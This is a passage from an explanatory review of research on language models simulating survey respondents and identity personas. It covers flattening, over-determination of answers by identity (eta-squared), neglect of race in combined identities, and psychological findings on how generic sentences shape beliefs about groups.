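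In 2007 the philosopher Miranda Fricker coined the term epistemic injustice for wrongs done to people as knowers. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) summarizes its two main forms. Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice leads listeners to give a speaker too little credibility. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when a society lacks the shared concepts that people need to make sense of their experience. A company that asks a model about blindness because blind people are expensive to recruit gives them no chance to be believed, even if it wouldn't disbelieve them. A product built on the model's answers may never reveal the mistake.

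*'Simulacrum of Stories'* (2024) applies the idea to research and argues that using models in place of participants in qualitative studies can systematically exclude some people from producing knowledge. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024) adds that identity prejudice impairs what everyone can know, not just the excluded group.

To measure whether the loss is unequal, Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues, in *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, compared how 193 people and five open models rated 50 identity groups. The models rated groups such as Black, gay and transgender women more negatively than people did, and groups such as white heterosexual men more positively. The models also matched human ratings less well for some groups than for others, and the gaps for disability, race and nationality were large enough to fail the study's fairness threshold.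 The result supports the concern about unequal accuracy but not the claim about out-group imitation, because the models were judging the groups rather than speaking as their members.

People sometimes have a good reason to speak for others. In *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a system that creates simulated people with Down syndrome for designers to talk to. They interviewed ten caregivers and professionals about the personas, and defended caregivers as a reliable proxy when people with Down syndrome can't give feedback themselves. Research on quality-of-life questionnaires partly supports this. But a caregiver who can report someone's health accurately may still want different things from that person, and the history of autism advocacy is mostly about such differences. Wu and colleagues hope to involve people with Down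 syndrome more closely in later work.

If a model could predict exactly what blind Americans think about immigration, its answers would not misportray them, but nobody would have asked them. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson hold that no technical improvement would remove this second concern. Their view is easiest to accept when the answer has consequences for the group, and hardest when the alternative is no study at all or one that would distress its participants. They accept that some such uses may be justified.

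### Whether newer models share these limits

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson predicted that newer models would probably still imitate outsiders and flatten groups as long as developers trained them to predict likely internet text. They made no claim about models trained differently, for example on text labeled with its authors' identities. The prediction still covers newer models that receive more training on human feedback after the usual pre-training, because GPT-4 had already received such training.

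Results so far support the prediction about flattening. The models that Narayanan Venkit and colleagues tested in 2025 varied less than people, even with the most detailed prompts. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) found that changing a persona's age, gender or student status made little difference to models' moral judgments. It points out that more answers from the same model are repeated samples from one system, not additional respondents. A larger simulated sample therefore doesn't restore the missing variety.

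The personas in that study differed too little from one another. In 2023, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson had found that models exaggerated the differences between identities, making them larger than in people's imitations. The results may differ because moral judgments on a rating scale leave less room for exaggeration than answers to an open question.

Comparisons with group members' own writing also continue to find misportrayal. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher, 2026) compared Reddit posts by disabled people with social media posts that GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral wrote as people with a disability, including blind and autistic people. The models idealized disabled life and left out much of the difficulty and distress in the Reddit posts. The posts they wrote as disabled people also had less to do with careers and entertainment than those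 they wrote as simply "a person".

Part of the difference in tone may be because people often post on Reddit to get help. This can't explain why the models wrote less about careers when the prompt mentioned a disability, since models wrote both sets of posts in that comparison.

Lutz and colleagues found that, in two of their five open models, simulated groups' opinions on survey questions were further from the real groups' opinions than random answers would have been.

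These studies show that newer models still misrepresent groups. None of them collected out-group imitations, so the prediction that the models also sound like outsiders still needs a direct test. That test would be more convincing if it screened out answers written by chatbots and asked imitators and group members for equally personal accounts. It would also need current models, since even GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, is several generations old by late 2026.

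Models do much better on some other comparisons with people. According to Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology, a study in *Nature* led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar found that models such as GPT-4 can predict the results of many social science experiments surprisingly well. This is compatible with flattening, because an experiment's result is usually a difference between averages, and a model can get an average right while giving nearly the same answer every time. Such a model would do badly in the study by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, who chose questions on which groups differ and looked at individual free-text answers.

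*Position* (2025) argues that the remaining problems with simulating people can be solved, and recommends prompts with more context and further training on social science data. The best-known example of richer context is a 2024 study by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, who simulated people using long interviews with them. *Generative artificial intelligence and the marginalization of minoritized knowledges in higher education* (2026) cites the simulations' score of 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll. That score is relative to how consistently the participants repeated their own answers two weeks later. The simulations used what each person had said, so their success doesn't contradict a prediction about prompts that supply only a group label. The 2026 paper, which is about disability, cautions that the score assumes participants from the best-documented populations.

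## How strongly identity fixes a simulated person's answers

Knowing that an American is conservative helps predict some of their opinions, but conservatives still disagree about a great deal. Simulated conservatives may disagree much less. An attribute in the prompt over-determines a model's answers when it predicts them more strongly than it predicts real people's answers. Researchers usually look for this in closed survey questions, because large surveys already record how real groups answered. They measure it by separating the differences between groups from the differences within them.

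### Differences between groups and within them

Suppose people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 5. The variance of their answers, meaning the average squared distance from the overall mean, is the sum of two parts. The between-group variance is what would remain if everyone gave their own group's average answer. The within-group variance is the average variance among members of the same group. Eta-squared, written η², is the share of the total that lies between groups:

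η² = between-group variance / (between-group variance + within-group variance)

The measure is 0 when all groups have the same average answer and 1 when the groups differ but everyone within a group gives the same answer.

In an invented example, two equally large groups have average answers of 2.9 and 3.1, and the variance within each is 1.0. Each average is 0.1 away from the overall mean of 3.0, so the between-group variance is 0.1², or 0.01. Eta-squared is then 0.01/1.01, about 0.01, which means that group membership accounts for about 1% of the variation. A model could raise that figure to 0.5 in several ways:

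| Answers | Group averages | Between-group variance | Within-group variance | η² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 2.9 and 3.1 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Model that makes members alike | 2.9 and 3.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Model that moves the groups apart | 2.0 and 4.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Model that does both | 2.5 and 3.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The model that only makes members alike gets both group averages exactly right, but its simulated people vary so little that a difference of 0.2 between the groups accounts for half the remaining variation. A high eta-squared therefore doesn't prove that a model exaggerates group differences, because flattening can produce the same number. The last row shows that a model can also flatten groups and exaggerate their differences at once.

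"Flattening" can mean a loss of variety within groups, which raises eta-squared, but some researchers use it to mean a loss of differences between groups, which lowers eta-squared. *When Synthetic Users Fail* uses the second meaning when it concludes that models over-determine identity instead of flattening groups, so its conclusion is compatible with the lack of variety within groups that other researchers have found in free text.

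### American and international surveys

That paper compares the answers of four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models of very different sizes) with people's answers to two large surveys. The surveys were the American General Social Survey and the latest wave of the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. For each question, the researchers took about 100 real respondents, gave the model a short profile of each one, and asked how that person would answer. The American profiles listed age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party. The international ones listed age, sex, education, type of settlement and country.

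The paper's main measure, the stereotyping index, is the model's eta-squared minus the human one:

Δη² = η² (model) − η² (people)

All three invented models in the table would score about 0.49. The real models scored much lower on a typical question, with a median index between 0.026 and 0.136 across models, surveys and prompt formats. This range excludes one case in which the smaller Llama model gave unusable replies 85% of the time. An attribute typically accounted for 3 to 14 percentage points more of the variation in the models' answers than in people's.

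The most extreme cases are far above the medians. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks but up to 67% of the variation in a model's answers. They explain about 10% of the variation in real people's views on whether men should earn the money while women look after the home, and 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers.

Both cases concern political views, and they are two of only three questions in the American index. Eta-squared needs answers that form a scale, which ruled out the survey's other seven questions, on topics such as abortion and the death penalty. To include them, the researchers used Cramér's V, which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how closely two sets of categories are associated, without treating the answers as numbers. Across all ten questions, the median V for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 0.152 higher than for real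 people. The excess was statistically significant in 22 of 40 combinations of question and attribute, so over-determination extends beyond the three questions but is far from universal.

In the international survey, the main attribute was the respondent's country. Education produced one of the most striking errors, on a question about whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people. The largest gap between education levels was less than 5 percentage points among real people, but 74 points in the model's answers.

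Sample size may account for part of the smaller effects. The researchers calculated the human eta-squared from thousands of people but the model's from about 100 simulated respondents per question. When a group has few members, its average can differ from the others by chance, which raises eta-squared. If k groups do not differ and the sample contains n respondents, the expected value is about (k − 1)/(n − 1). For the survey's seven categories of political views and 100 respondents, that is 6/99, or about 6%, which is larger than several of the medians. The paper's confidence intervals don't correct for this, because they come from resampling the same small set of respondents. But chance can't produce values anywhere near 67%, so sample size doesn't explain the extreme cases.

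### What the errors would do to a decision

Companies often use surveys to find out which group holds an attitude most strongly, so they can aim a product or message at it. The researchers calculated what a company would conclude if it asked a model instead. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap between the highest and lowest groups was typically 2.3 times the real gap in the American survey and 2.5 times in the international one. The model got the highest group wrong in 50% of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones.

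Simulated groups also disagreed where real groups hardly did. In 28% of the international comparisons, the real groups differed by no more than 10 percentage points but the simulated groups differed by at least 25. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and the larger Llama model, the figure reached 41%. For example, between 13% and 24% of Americans in each political category have a great deal of confidence in banks, but a company that relied on the model would think trust in them was a partisan issue.

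These figures also depend on small samples, and small samples of real people would produce some wide gaps and wrong winners too. Repeating the calculation with samples of 100 real respondents per question would show how many of the errors come from the models. Until someone does this, the 50% and 72% are best read as error rates for a small simulated survey, the kind many companies would run.

Tying opinions closely to identity didn't help the models predict individuals. A simple lookup table, which returns the most common answer among real people with similar attributes, correctly predicted 58.9% of the American answers, and no model did better. In the international survey, models that had to give a single answer were 14 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table.

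The models did much better on the overall distribution of answers, at least when the prompt asked for the probability of each option. In the American survey, these distributions were close to the real ones. A company that compared only the overall percentages could still be badly wrong about which groups disagree. A more capable model would not necessarily help. With that prompt, the median stereotyping index on the American survey was 0.104 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.059 for the smaller Haiku.

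### Simulated people matched with real ones

Comparing equal numbers of real and simulated people avoids the problem of sample size. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) did this with 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Suchecki and Florès built one persona from each participant and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini to answer 15 questions on subjects such as trust, politics, immigration and climate change. They compared each answer with the real participant's.

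The profiles were much more detailed than those in the other surveys. Each had 31 attributes: the person's country, nine facts (such as age, education, health and household income) and 21 personal values. For the values, participants had said how much they resembled someone who cares about things like following rules, being rich or protecting nature.

Suchecki and Florès trained a regression to predict the answers from all 31 attributes and tested it on people it had not seen. The share of variation it predicts, R², plays the same role as eta-squared but covers many attributes together. They then converted the result into units of human variance:

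explained variance = R² × (variance of the model's answers / variance of people's answers)

If a model's answers had half the variance of people's and the profile predicted 80% of it, the result would be 0.4.

The variance explained by the profile was 0.192 for real people, 0.617 for people simulated with Gemini and 0.468 for those simulated with GPT-5-mini. The unexplained variance was 0.808 for real people, 0.255 for Gemini and 0.147 for GPT-5-mini. The profile therefore moved the simulated answers further apart than it moved real ones, and simulated people with similar profiles also gave more similar answers than real people did. The last row of the invented example shows the same combination.

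The balance between the two depends on the question. In both models, the profile alone produced about 1.22 times as much variance as exists among all the real participants on whether obedience is the most important value for children to learn. On interest in politics, however, GPT-5-mini made 88.6% of its personas "quite interested", compared with 33.2% of real Europeans. The profile therefore explained variance equal to only 0.054 of the human total, compared with 0.208 in real life, but this was still 41% of the variance in GPT-5-mini's answers.

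Survey error probably doesn't explain why people's answers are less predictable than GPT-5-mini's. People misread questions, change their minds or pick an answer at random, which makes them look less predictable than they are. But Suchecki and Florès calculated that, for a typical question, such errors would have to account for more than three-quarters of the variation in people's answers to explain the gap, which is implausible for an established survey.

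### Personal values and social identity

Most of this effect comes from attributes that people would not usually call social groups. The table breaks down the explained variance by type of attribute, in units of human variance.

| Part of the profile | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.060 | 0.087 | 0.037 |
| Age, gender, education, income, health and similar facts | 0.059 | 0.221 | 0.081 |
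| Personal values | 0.072 | 0.310 | 0.351 |

Without the personal values, the profile would explain 11.8% of the variance in GPT-5-mini's answers and 11.9% in people's, so it would not over-determine that model's answers. For Gemini it would explain 30.8%, still more than twice the human figure. Of the two models in this study, only Gemini therefore provides evidence that social categories over-determine answers. The profiles also left out race and religion.

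The effect of the values is less surprising given how closely some of them match the questions. A persona described as caring about following rules has almost been given its view of obedience, and that value alone accounted for 67% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers about obedience. Caring for nature accounted for 62% of the predictable variation in the model's answers about whether it felt personally responsible for reducing climate change, compared with 25% among real people, whose answers depended more on their country. People often hold a value without applying it to every related question, whereas the models' answers seem to follow from whichever attribute is closest in meaning to the question.

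The layout of the prompt may have encouraged this. The values always came immediately before the question, and Suchecki and Florès did not test another order. For each question, they also took 1,000 profiles and removed the three attributes that most influenced GPT-5-mini's answers. The explained variance fell by about half, from 0.427 to 0.230. The remaining 28 attributes had explained only 0.184 when the prompt included the whole profile, so they gained some influence. Similarly, Michailidis and colleagues found that soccer divided their simulated users more once the political statements were gone.

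The answers were no more hesitant or varied when the profile left out the three attributes. The most common answer to each question made up 55% of replies, compared with 45% with the full profile. When GPT-5-mini answered every question three times, the variation between repetitions was only 12% of the human variation that the profile did not explain.

The detailed profiles also did not enable the models to reproduce individual participants' answers accurately. The models' answers correlated with the real participants' answers at an average of 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini, while a regression trained on other people's answers reached 0.44 from the same attributes. Suchecki and Florès describe the models as giving the typical answer for a profile, although the models often misjudge what is typical.

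Florès founded a company that sells synthetic survey samples, and Suchecki works for a consulting and technology company. They state that neither company had a role in the study. Their main result seems credible, because a seller of synthetic respondents doesn't obviously benefit from a finding that such respondents are poor substitutes for individuals. Their advice calls for more caution. They recommend synthetic respondents for comparing broad segments of a population, but in those comparisons the other models exaggerated gaps and often chose the wrong group.

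### Clusters of similar answers

Eta-squared is calculated for one question at a time. Hexi Wang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in whole sets of answers. They gave the demographic profiles of 2,000 World Values Survey participants to Llama-3.1-8B and divided the participants into three groups by social class, income, education and household finances. They calculated how close each person's answers were to those of the rest of their group and to those of the nearest other group.

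If a is the average distance to a person's own group and b the average distance to the nearest other group, the person's silhouette score is:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A person at an average distance of 0.8 from their own group and 1.0 from the nearest other group would score 0.2. A score near 0 means the groups overlap, and a negative score means the person is closer to another group.

The average silhouette score was −0.02 for people and 0.19 for the model. It was almost impossible to tell from real people's answers which of the three groups they belonged to. The model's groups were easier to tell apart, though still far from completely separate. Like eta-squared, the silhouette score compares two distances, so it can't show by itself whether the groups moved apart or each became tighter. The result also covers only one small model and one way of dividing people. But it adds to the earlier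 results because none of the profiles contained political opinions or personal values. Social and economic facts were enough for the model to produce distinct classes that are barely detectable in real people's answers.

### Combining two identities

Crenshaw's work on intersectionality showed why it matters that people belong to several groups at once, but surveys often include too few people with a particular combination of identities to study them. One round of the American Trends Panel, a large survey by the Pew Research Center, includes only about thirty Black Republicans. A model could simulate a thousand in minutes, but their answers would be useful only if they reflected both identities.

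*Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) tested whether models do this by comparing eight models with 15 rounds of the panel from 2017 to 2021. Each prompt described people by one, two or three of seven attributes: age, gender, race, income, party, religion and education. The model had to estimate how many of 1,000 imaginary people who fitted the description would give each possible answer.

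Rennard and Xypolopoulos first examined how identities combine in real people. Suppose 40% of Americans agree with some statement, along with 45% of women and 30% of people under 30. Women then differ from the overall figure by +5 percentage points and people under 30 by −10. If these shifts add up, 35% of young women will agree. Real opinions come close to this. The median estimated weight of each identity in the combined group was 0.95, where 1 would mean exact addition.

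This makes simple addition a fair test for a model that simulates polls. It does not refute intersectionality, which concerns people's experiences and the institutions they deal with as well as poll percentages. Real groups also become more distinctive as identities combine. The paper measures distinctiveness as a squared distance from the population's answers, and by that measure groups with three shared attributes were 2.5 times as distinctive as groups with one.

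The main test of the models uses their mistakes. For each group, the researchers subtracted the real percentages from the simulated ones, which gives a list of errors with one number per answer option. If a model uses both identities when it simulates young women, its errors should resemble the sum of its errors for women and its errors for young people. If it uses only one, they should resemble the errors for that identity alone. In symbols, with e for the list of errors and A and B for the two identities, the alternatives are:

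- both identities: e(A and B) ≈ e(A) + e(B)
- one identity: e(A and B) ≈ e(A), or e(A and B) ≈ e(B)

The researchers used cosine similarity to determine which prediction was closer. For GPT-4o-mini, the prediction based on a single identity was closer in 78.4% of cases. The other models ranged from 75.3% for Gemma-2-9B to 81.2% for Mistral-7B, with the two newest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, at 79.1% and 77.8%.

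### Calibrating the test

A figure of 78.4% is hard to interpret without knowing what a perfect model would score. It would not be zero, because the single-identity prediction has two chances to win and random variation will sometimes favor one of them. Rennard and Xypolopoulos therefore built artificial cases from GPT-4o-mini's real errors and the random variation between its repeated runs. When they constructed the cases so that both identities counted fully, a single identity still won 40.3% of the time. When only one identity counted, it won 84.3% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's result can then be placed between these limits:

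(78.4 − 40.3) / (84.3 − 40.3) ≈ 0.87

On this scale, 0 means the model adds the identities and 1 means it uses only one. The eight models scored between 0.83 and 0.95, with limits calculated separately for each model from its own random variation.

Much of a model's error on a question is the same whichever group it simulates, so adding the errors for two groups counts this shared part twice, which could distort the comparison. The researchers corrected for this, and the scores hardly changed, ranging from 0.80 to 0.95. They also repeated the test on the answers themselves. Addition was the better prediction in 44.4% of cases for real people and 9.3% for GPT-4o-mini. Even if the answers had been perfectly additive, random variation would have limited these figures to 49.3% and 29.7%, so only the figure for real people was close to its limit.

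The result doesn't prove that the models ignore the other identity completely, because a model that gave it only a little weight would score much the same. The third attribute in a profile contributed almost nothing. Adding up all three gave the best prediction in 7.8% to 10% of cases, compared with 67.2% for artificial cases built to be perfectly additive.

Telling GPT-4o-mini to take both identities into account, or to reason step by step, left its result almost unchanged. Claude Haiku 4.5 relied on a single identity slightly more often when given the same instructions. Reversing the order of the attributes also had little effect, and Haiku kept the same identity in 88% of cases.

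The simulated answers were inaccurate mainly because GPT-4o-mini was already wrong about single identities, such as women or young people, and less because it lost an identity when asked about young women. Adding together its own answers for single identities gave slightly worse results than its answers for the combination. Adding the real survey results for single identities gave an average error about a quarter as large as the model's. If developers corrected the model's answers for single identities, its failure to combine them would matter much more for accuracy.

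### Which identity survives

A model that can use only one identity attribute should keep the one with the larger effect on real opinions about the question. The models did so in 53% to 58% of cases, barely above the 50% to 52% expected by chance.

Across the five models with the fullest data, race survived 9.5 percentage points less often than its effect on real opinions warranted, religion survived 5 points less often, and gender survived 12.5 points more often. Race survived less often than warranted on all 15 survey topics, including racial issues. In GPT-4o-mini, Black, Hispanic, Asian, mixed-race, atheist and Jewish identities survived 19 to 23 points less often than warranted, while white identity survived 16 points more often.

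These figures show that models discard race and religion too often, though not always. This is still a serious problem for anyone simulating a small group. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos compared GPT-4o-mini's answers for a combined identity with its answers for each part, party outweighed race 73% of the time, so its simulated Black Republicans probably answer more like Republicans in general than like Black Americans in general.

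GPT-4o-mini's answers for single identities support the same conclusion. The table shows the average share of a group that would have to change its answers to match the whole population.

| Attribute | Real people | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 3.9% | 7.4% |
| Party | 7.1% | 13.0% |
| Race | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Religion | 8.8% | 9.3% |

The model nearly doubled the effects of gender and party but left those of race and religion about the same size. This fits the American results on confidence in banks and gender roles, where political views produced the extreme cases. Over-determination is therefore stronger for some identities than for others, and a study that measures it only for political views will overestimate it for race.

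Rennard and Xypolopoulos also tested whether people with unusual combinations of traits, such as Republican atheists, are harder to simulate. The raw errors were largest for the rarest groups, but this was because the survey included too few of their members to measure the real percentages reliably. After the researchers allowed for this, the errors were no larger for unusual groups than for common ones. Earlier findings about personas with unexpected opinions came from free text, so they may still hold there.

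Within each group, the simulated answers were more spread out across the options than the real ones, which seems to contradict flattening. This is probably because the prompt asked the model to describe 1,000 people at once, which makes it likely to put some of them in every category. When the researchers asked for one simulated person at a time, the answers were more concentrated. Evidently, a model can describe disagreement within a group better than it can produce it by playing the members one by one. GPT-4o-mini therefore exaggerates the effect of party by making the groups' answers more different from each other, not by making the answers within each group more alike.

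### Race in prose and race in opinions

The neglect of race in survey answers is surprising because race is prominent in free text, even in the most detailed personas that Narayanan Venkit and colleagues generated. A difference between models can't fully explain the contrast, since both studies included GPT-4o.

The two results are compatible because word counts measure how often a persona mentions a group, while survey comparisons measure how much an identity changes the answers. A simulated Black engineer can mention heritage and resilience in every paragraph and still give the same opinion on taxes as a simulated white engineer. The model would then portray race as central to her identity but give it too little influence on her opinions.

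The reasons models would do this are conjecture. One possible reason is that asking for a self-description invites the persona to talk about race, while asking about paying bills does not. Models may also have learned to associate race with culture and family more than with policy opinions, or to avoid attributing political opinions to a race. None of these studies can separate the explanations, because the prompts, the questions and the other attributes all differed. A direct test would have one model describe itself as a Black Republican, answer the survey questions as the same persona, then repeat both tasks with each identity removed in turn.

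## Generic sentences and what they do to readers' beliefs

Portrayals of a group matter partly because they can affect what readers believe about it. Psychologists have studied this largely through generic sentences, such as "women are nurturing," which generalize about a kind without stating a quantity. Many of their experiments use short texts about invented groups, so applying the results to model output takes some care.

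### Generalizations that survive exceptions

"This girl likes pink" describes one child, and "many girls like pink" makes a claim about numbers that a survey could refute. "Girls like pink" gives no number. According to *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language*, a single boy who ignores trucks disproves "all boys play with trucks" but not "boys play with trucks". This is probably because "all boys" refers to separate individuals, whereas "boys" refers to the category as one thing.

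The share of members who have a trait doesn't settle whether people accept a generic. Most people accept "lions have manes" and reject "lions are male", although more lions are male than have manes. They also accept "mosquitoes carry malaria", which is true of fewer than 1% of mosquitoes, as Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?*

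The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie explains such cases by arguing that generics express the mind's default way of generalizing, which picks out characteristic or dangerous traits of a kind without counting how many members have them. On her account, someone who accepts a frightening generic about a group after a few incidents also assumes that the other members are disposed to act the same way. This assumption implies a shared nature, because if even members who have never acted that way are disposed to, the disposition must come from something they have in common.

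In *How generic language shapes the development of social thought*, Rhodes, Gelman and Leslie (2025) point to the speaker's choice of words as another reason. A parent who says "boys play baseball" could have said "kids play baseball" or "this boy plays baseball." A child who notices the choice may conclude that boys are a distinct sort of person.

### The Zarpie experiments

Real groups are poor material for experiments on wording because participants already have opinions about them. So in 2012 Marjorie Rhodes, Leslie and Christina Tworek invented a people called Zarpies, who matched no familiar group. Children and adults went through a picture book about individual Zarpies with odd habits. The text was generic for some participants ("Zarpies sleep in tall trees") and specific for others ("This Zarpie sleeps in tall trees" or "This one sleeps in tall trees").

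Participants then answered questions such as whether a child born to a Zarpie and adopted by someone else would take after the birth mother or the adoptive mother. *Giving Generic Language Another Thought*, by Neufeld, Bosse and colleagues, recounts that both children and adults gave more essentialist answers after the generic book than after the other two. The books about "Zarpies" and "this Zarpie" named the same group and described the same habits, so neither the label nor the habits can explain the difference. According to Rhodes and colleagues, the effect in experiments of this type lasted at least several days, and participants also became more likely to think that a Zarpie could not change its tastes.

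The 2012 team then tested the reverse direction by leading some parents to hold essentialist views of Zarpies and recording how they talked about Zarpies to their children. These parents produced more than twice as many generics as they otherwise would have. Essentialist beliefs thus lead speakers to use generics, which lead listeners to essentialist beliefs. Wodak, Leslie and Rhodes (2015), in *What a Loaded Generalization*, regard this as an important way for such beliefs to pass between generations, given that cultures differ so much in which social groups they essentialize.

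Everyday conversation between parents and children shows a similar pattern, even when the parents mean well. Parents who use proportionally more generics about gender tend to have children with more essentialist views of gender, and this holds even for generics that contradict a stereotype, such as "girls play football." In the United States, parents who made more generic statements about race had children with more racial bias, although most of the statements were about racism, as in "Black people face discrimination." These are correlations, and parents who speak this way may also convey essentialist views by other means. Still, the findings give some reason to doubt that favorable content makes a generic such as "Black women are resilient" harmless.

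### Kinds without essences

The philosopher Jennifer Saul pointed out in 2017 that many of these experiments compared generics only with sentences about one individual. Readers might react the same way to "many Zarpies" or "most Zarpies", in which case the danger would come from generalizing, not from the generic form. When Elena Hoicka and colleagues tested "most" in 2021, both it and the generic led children and adults to expect that a new Zarpie would also sleep in trees. Neither wording made them more likely to think that a Zarpie raised elsewhere would sleep in trees.

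Noyes and Keil (2019), in *Generics designate kinds but not always essences*, separated two beliefs that earlier experiments often combined. One is that a group is a kind, meaning its members are basically alike and a fact about one probably applies to the rest. The other is that it has an essence, meaning something internal causes the members' behavior and nobody can leave the group. Adults who read generics about an invented group called Vawns became much more likely to see them as a kind but only slightly more likely to attribute an essence to them. In another experiment, generics increased belief in an essence only when they described biological traits.

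This partly repeats the disagreement over group unity, which David Hamilton would exclude from essentialism. The belief that Vawns are all basically the same underneath sounds like essentialism to many psychologists, as Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge, but Noyes and Keil count it as belief in a kind. The experiments therefore conflict partly because the teams defined "essence" differently.

*There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development* (Noyes and Keil, 2020) reports a preregistered study of 240 American children aged four to nine. The children heard 16 generic statements about people called Vawnsies. Half heard biological statements, such as that Vawnsies feel sick when they drink milk, and the rest heard cultural ones, such as that Vawnsies believe fish talk to God.

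The researchers tested for belief in a kind by showing a child someone with a trait such as freckled feet and asking whether he had it because he was a Vawnsie. The children agreed 87% of the time. To test for belief in an essence, the researchers described a baby born to a Vawnsie woman and raised by an American one, and asked whether it would grow up to have the Vawnsie traits. Children who had heard biological statements said yes 65% of the time, compared with 27% for those who had heard cultural statements. The four- and five-year-olds' answers did not depend on which statements they had heard, and they said yes only 38% of the time overall. They seem to have assumed that Vawnsies learn their traits, whereas a built-in bias towards essences would have produced the opposite answer.

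However, every child in Noyes and Keil's study heard generics. No group heard only about "this Vawnsie" before answering the question about the baby, so the study can't show whether the 27% would have been lower without generics. An experiment that Rhodes and colleagues describe makes this comparison. Some children heard that Zarpies have striped hair because they are taught to paint it, and others heard the same explanation about one Zarpie at a time. The generic version still made children more likely to see the group's features as innate and inflexible. Both results can be true if cultural content keeps belief in an essence low while the generic form raises it somewhat.

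The dispute matters for model text because much of what sets prompted groups apart is cultural, such as food, family, faith and heritage. If Noyes and Keil are right, an adult who reads "Latinas put family first" would probably come to see Latinas as very similar to one another but attribute the similarity to upbringing. This belief falls short of biological essentialism but is close to cultural essentialism.

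### Abstract wording in model text

Generics are an extreme case of the abstract language people use to describe others. People describe behavior that fits a stereotype more abstractly than behavior that doesn't, a tendency psychologists call linguistic expectancy bias. For example, if a German colleague arrives early, someone who expects Germans to be punctual may say "she is punctual", while someone without that expectation may say "she got there at ten to nine." The first description is more abstract because it turns one morning's behavior into a lasting trait.

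In *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias*, Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli (2025) tested whether models show this bias and whether identity prompts change it. They took stereotypes for the test from 867 comments in a Reddit thread on the question "What stereotype is 100% accurate about you?" They labeled the comments to create Self-Stereo, a dataset of 710 pairs of a category and an attribute, such as "German" and "always on time". Nationality was the most common type of category, followed by gender and race.

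Six open models, three Llama and three Qwen, wrote a short text about a person from a given social group who had a given attribute. The attribute was a stereotype of the group, its negation (a German who is not always on time) or something unrelated (a German who hates mice). The models wrote each text once as a plain AI assistant and once as each of 11 personas, including a conservative, a socialist, a Baby Boomer and a member of Generation Z. The personas usually did not belong to the group they were writing about.

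The researchers used three measures instead of a single abstraction score. Concreteness is the average rating, from 1 to 5, of how much a text's words refer to things people can perceive. Specificity estimates how narrow the nouns and adjectives are, partly from a dictionary that arranges nouns from general to particular, so "poodle" would score higher than "animal." Negation is the share of a text's words that are negations such as "not," which people use more when describing someone who defies a stereotype.

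| Text | Concreteness | Specificity | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | 3.35 | 2.09 | 0.01 |
| Llama models as assistant | 3.06 | 2.14 | 0.005 |
| Qwen models as assistant | 2.92 | 2.10 | 0.003 |

The scores were almost the same whether a text described a stereotypical German or an unusual one. The persona also made little difference. Texts by political personas were slightly less concrete than the assistant's, by about 0.05 in the two smaller Llama models, and texts by generational personas were about as concrete or slightly more so. A Millennial persona described Millennials much as the other personas did, whereas real people tend to write less abstractly about members of their own group.

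Personas did change the wording. The researchers compared 720 texts from the two largest models by hand, and the persona's version of a stereotypical pair scored 2.7 for similarity to the assistant's version, on a scale where 5 meant the same. Some familiar themes recurred in these texts, including resilience to hardship among marginalized groups.

Sommerauer and colleagues conclude that the models write abstract, stereotyped descriptions whatever persona they are given. The evidence that the descriptions are abstract is stronger than the evidence that they are stereotyped. The models showed hardly any linguistic expectancy bias, which is a difference between how someone describes expected and unexpected behavior. The claim that all the texts are stereotyped depends instead on their overall abstractness, and the only human texts available for comparison are Reddit comments of about 27 words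 or word pieces, in which people talk about themselves. The larger models' texts were about four times as long and described someone else, and these differences alone could make them less concrete.

These measures also can't detect generics. "Germans wear leather shorts" is generic, but it would score well because its words are concrete. Counting generics directly is harder because no single grammatical form marks them in English. For example, "a cat is a feline" is generic but "a cat showed up" is not. Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues counted generics in ordinary web text by training a classifier to find candidates and having people check them, and researchers could apply the same procedure to identity-prompted text.

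### Which generics models accept

Models also have to judge generalizations, for example when a user asks whether one is true. An October 2026 study, *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (Abassy, Feng and colleagues), compares their judgments with a formula fitted to people's. The formula uses two quantities. Prevalence, P, is how likely a member of the kind is to have the property, from 0 to 100. Cue validity, C, is how likely something with the property is to belong to the kind, from −3 to 3. For statements that attribute a property to a kind, acceptability on a scale from −3 to 3 is roughly:

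A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01(P × C)

Under the formula, a rare property can support a generic if it sets the kind apart. A property with a prevalence of only 10 but a cue validity of 2.5, as might be true of mosquitoes and malaria, scores about 1.2, so people would accept the generic. A property with a prevalence of 50 and a cue validity of −2, as might be true of lions and being male, scores about −1.1, so people would reject the generic.

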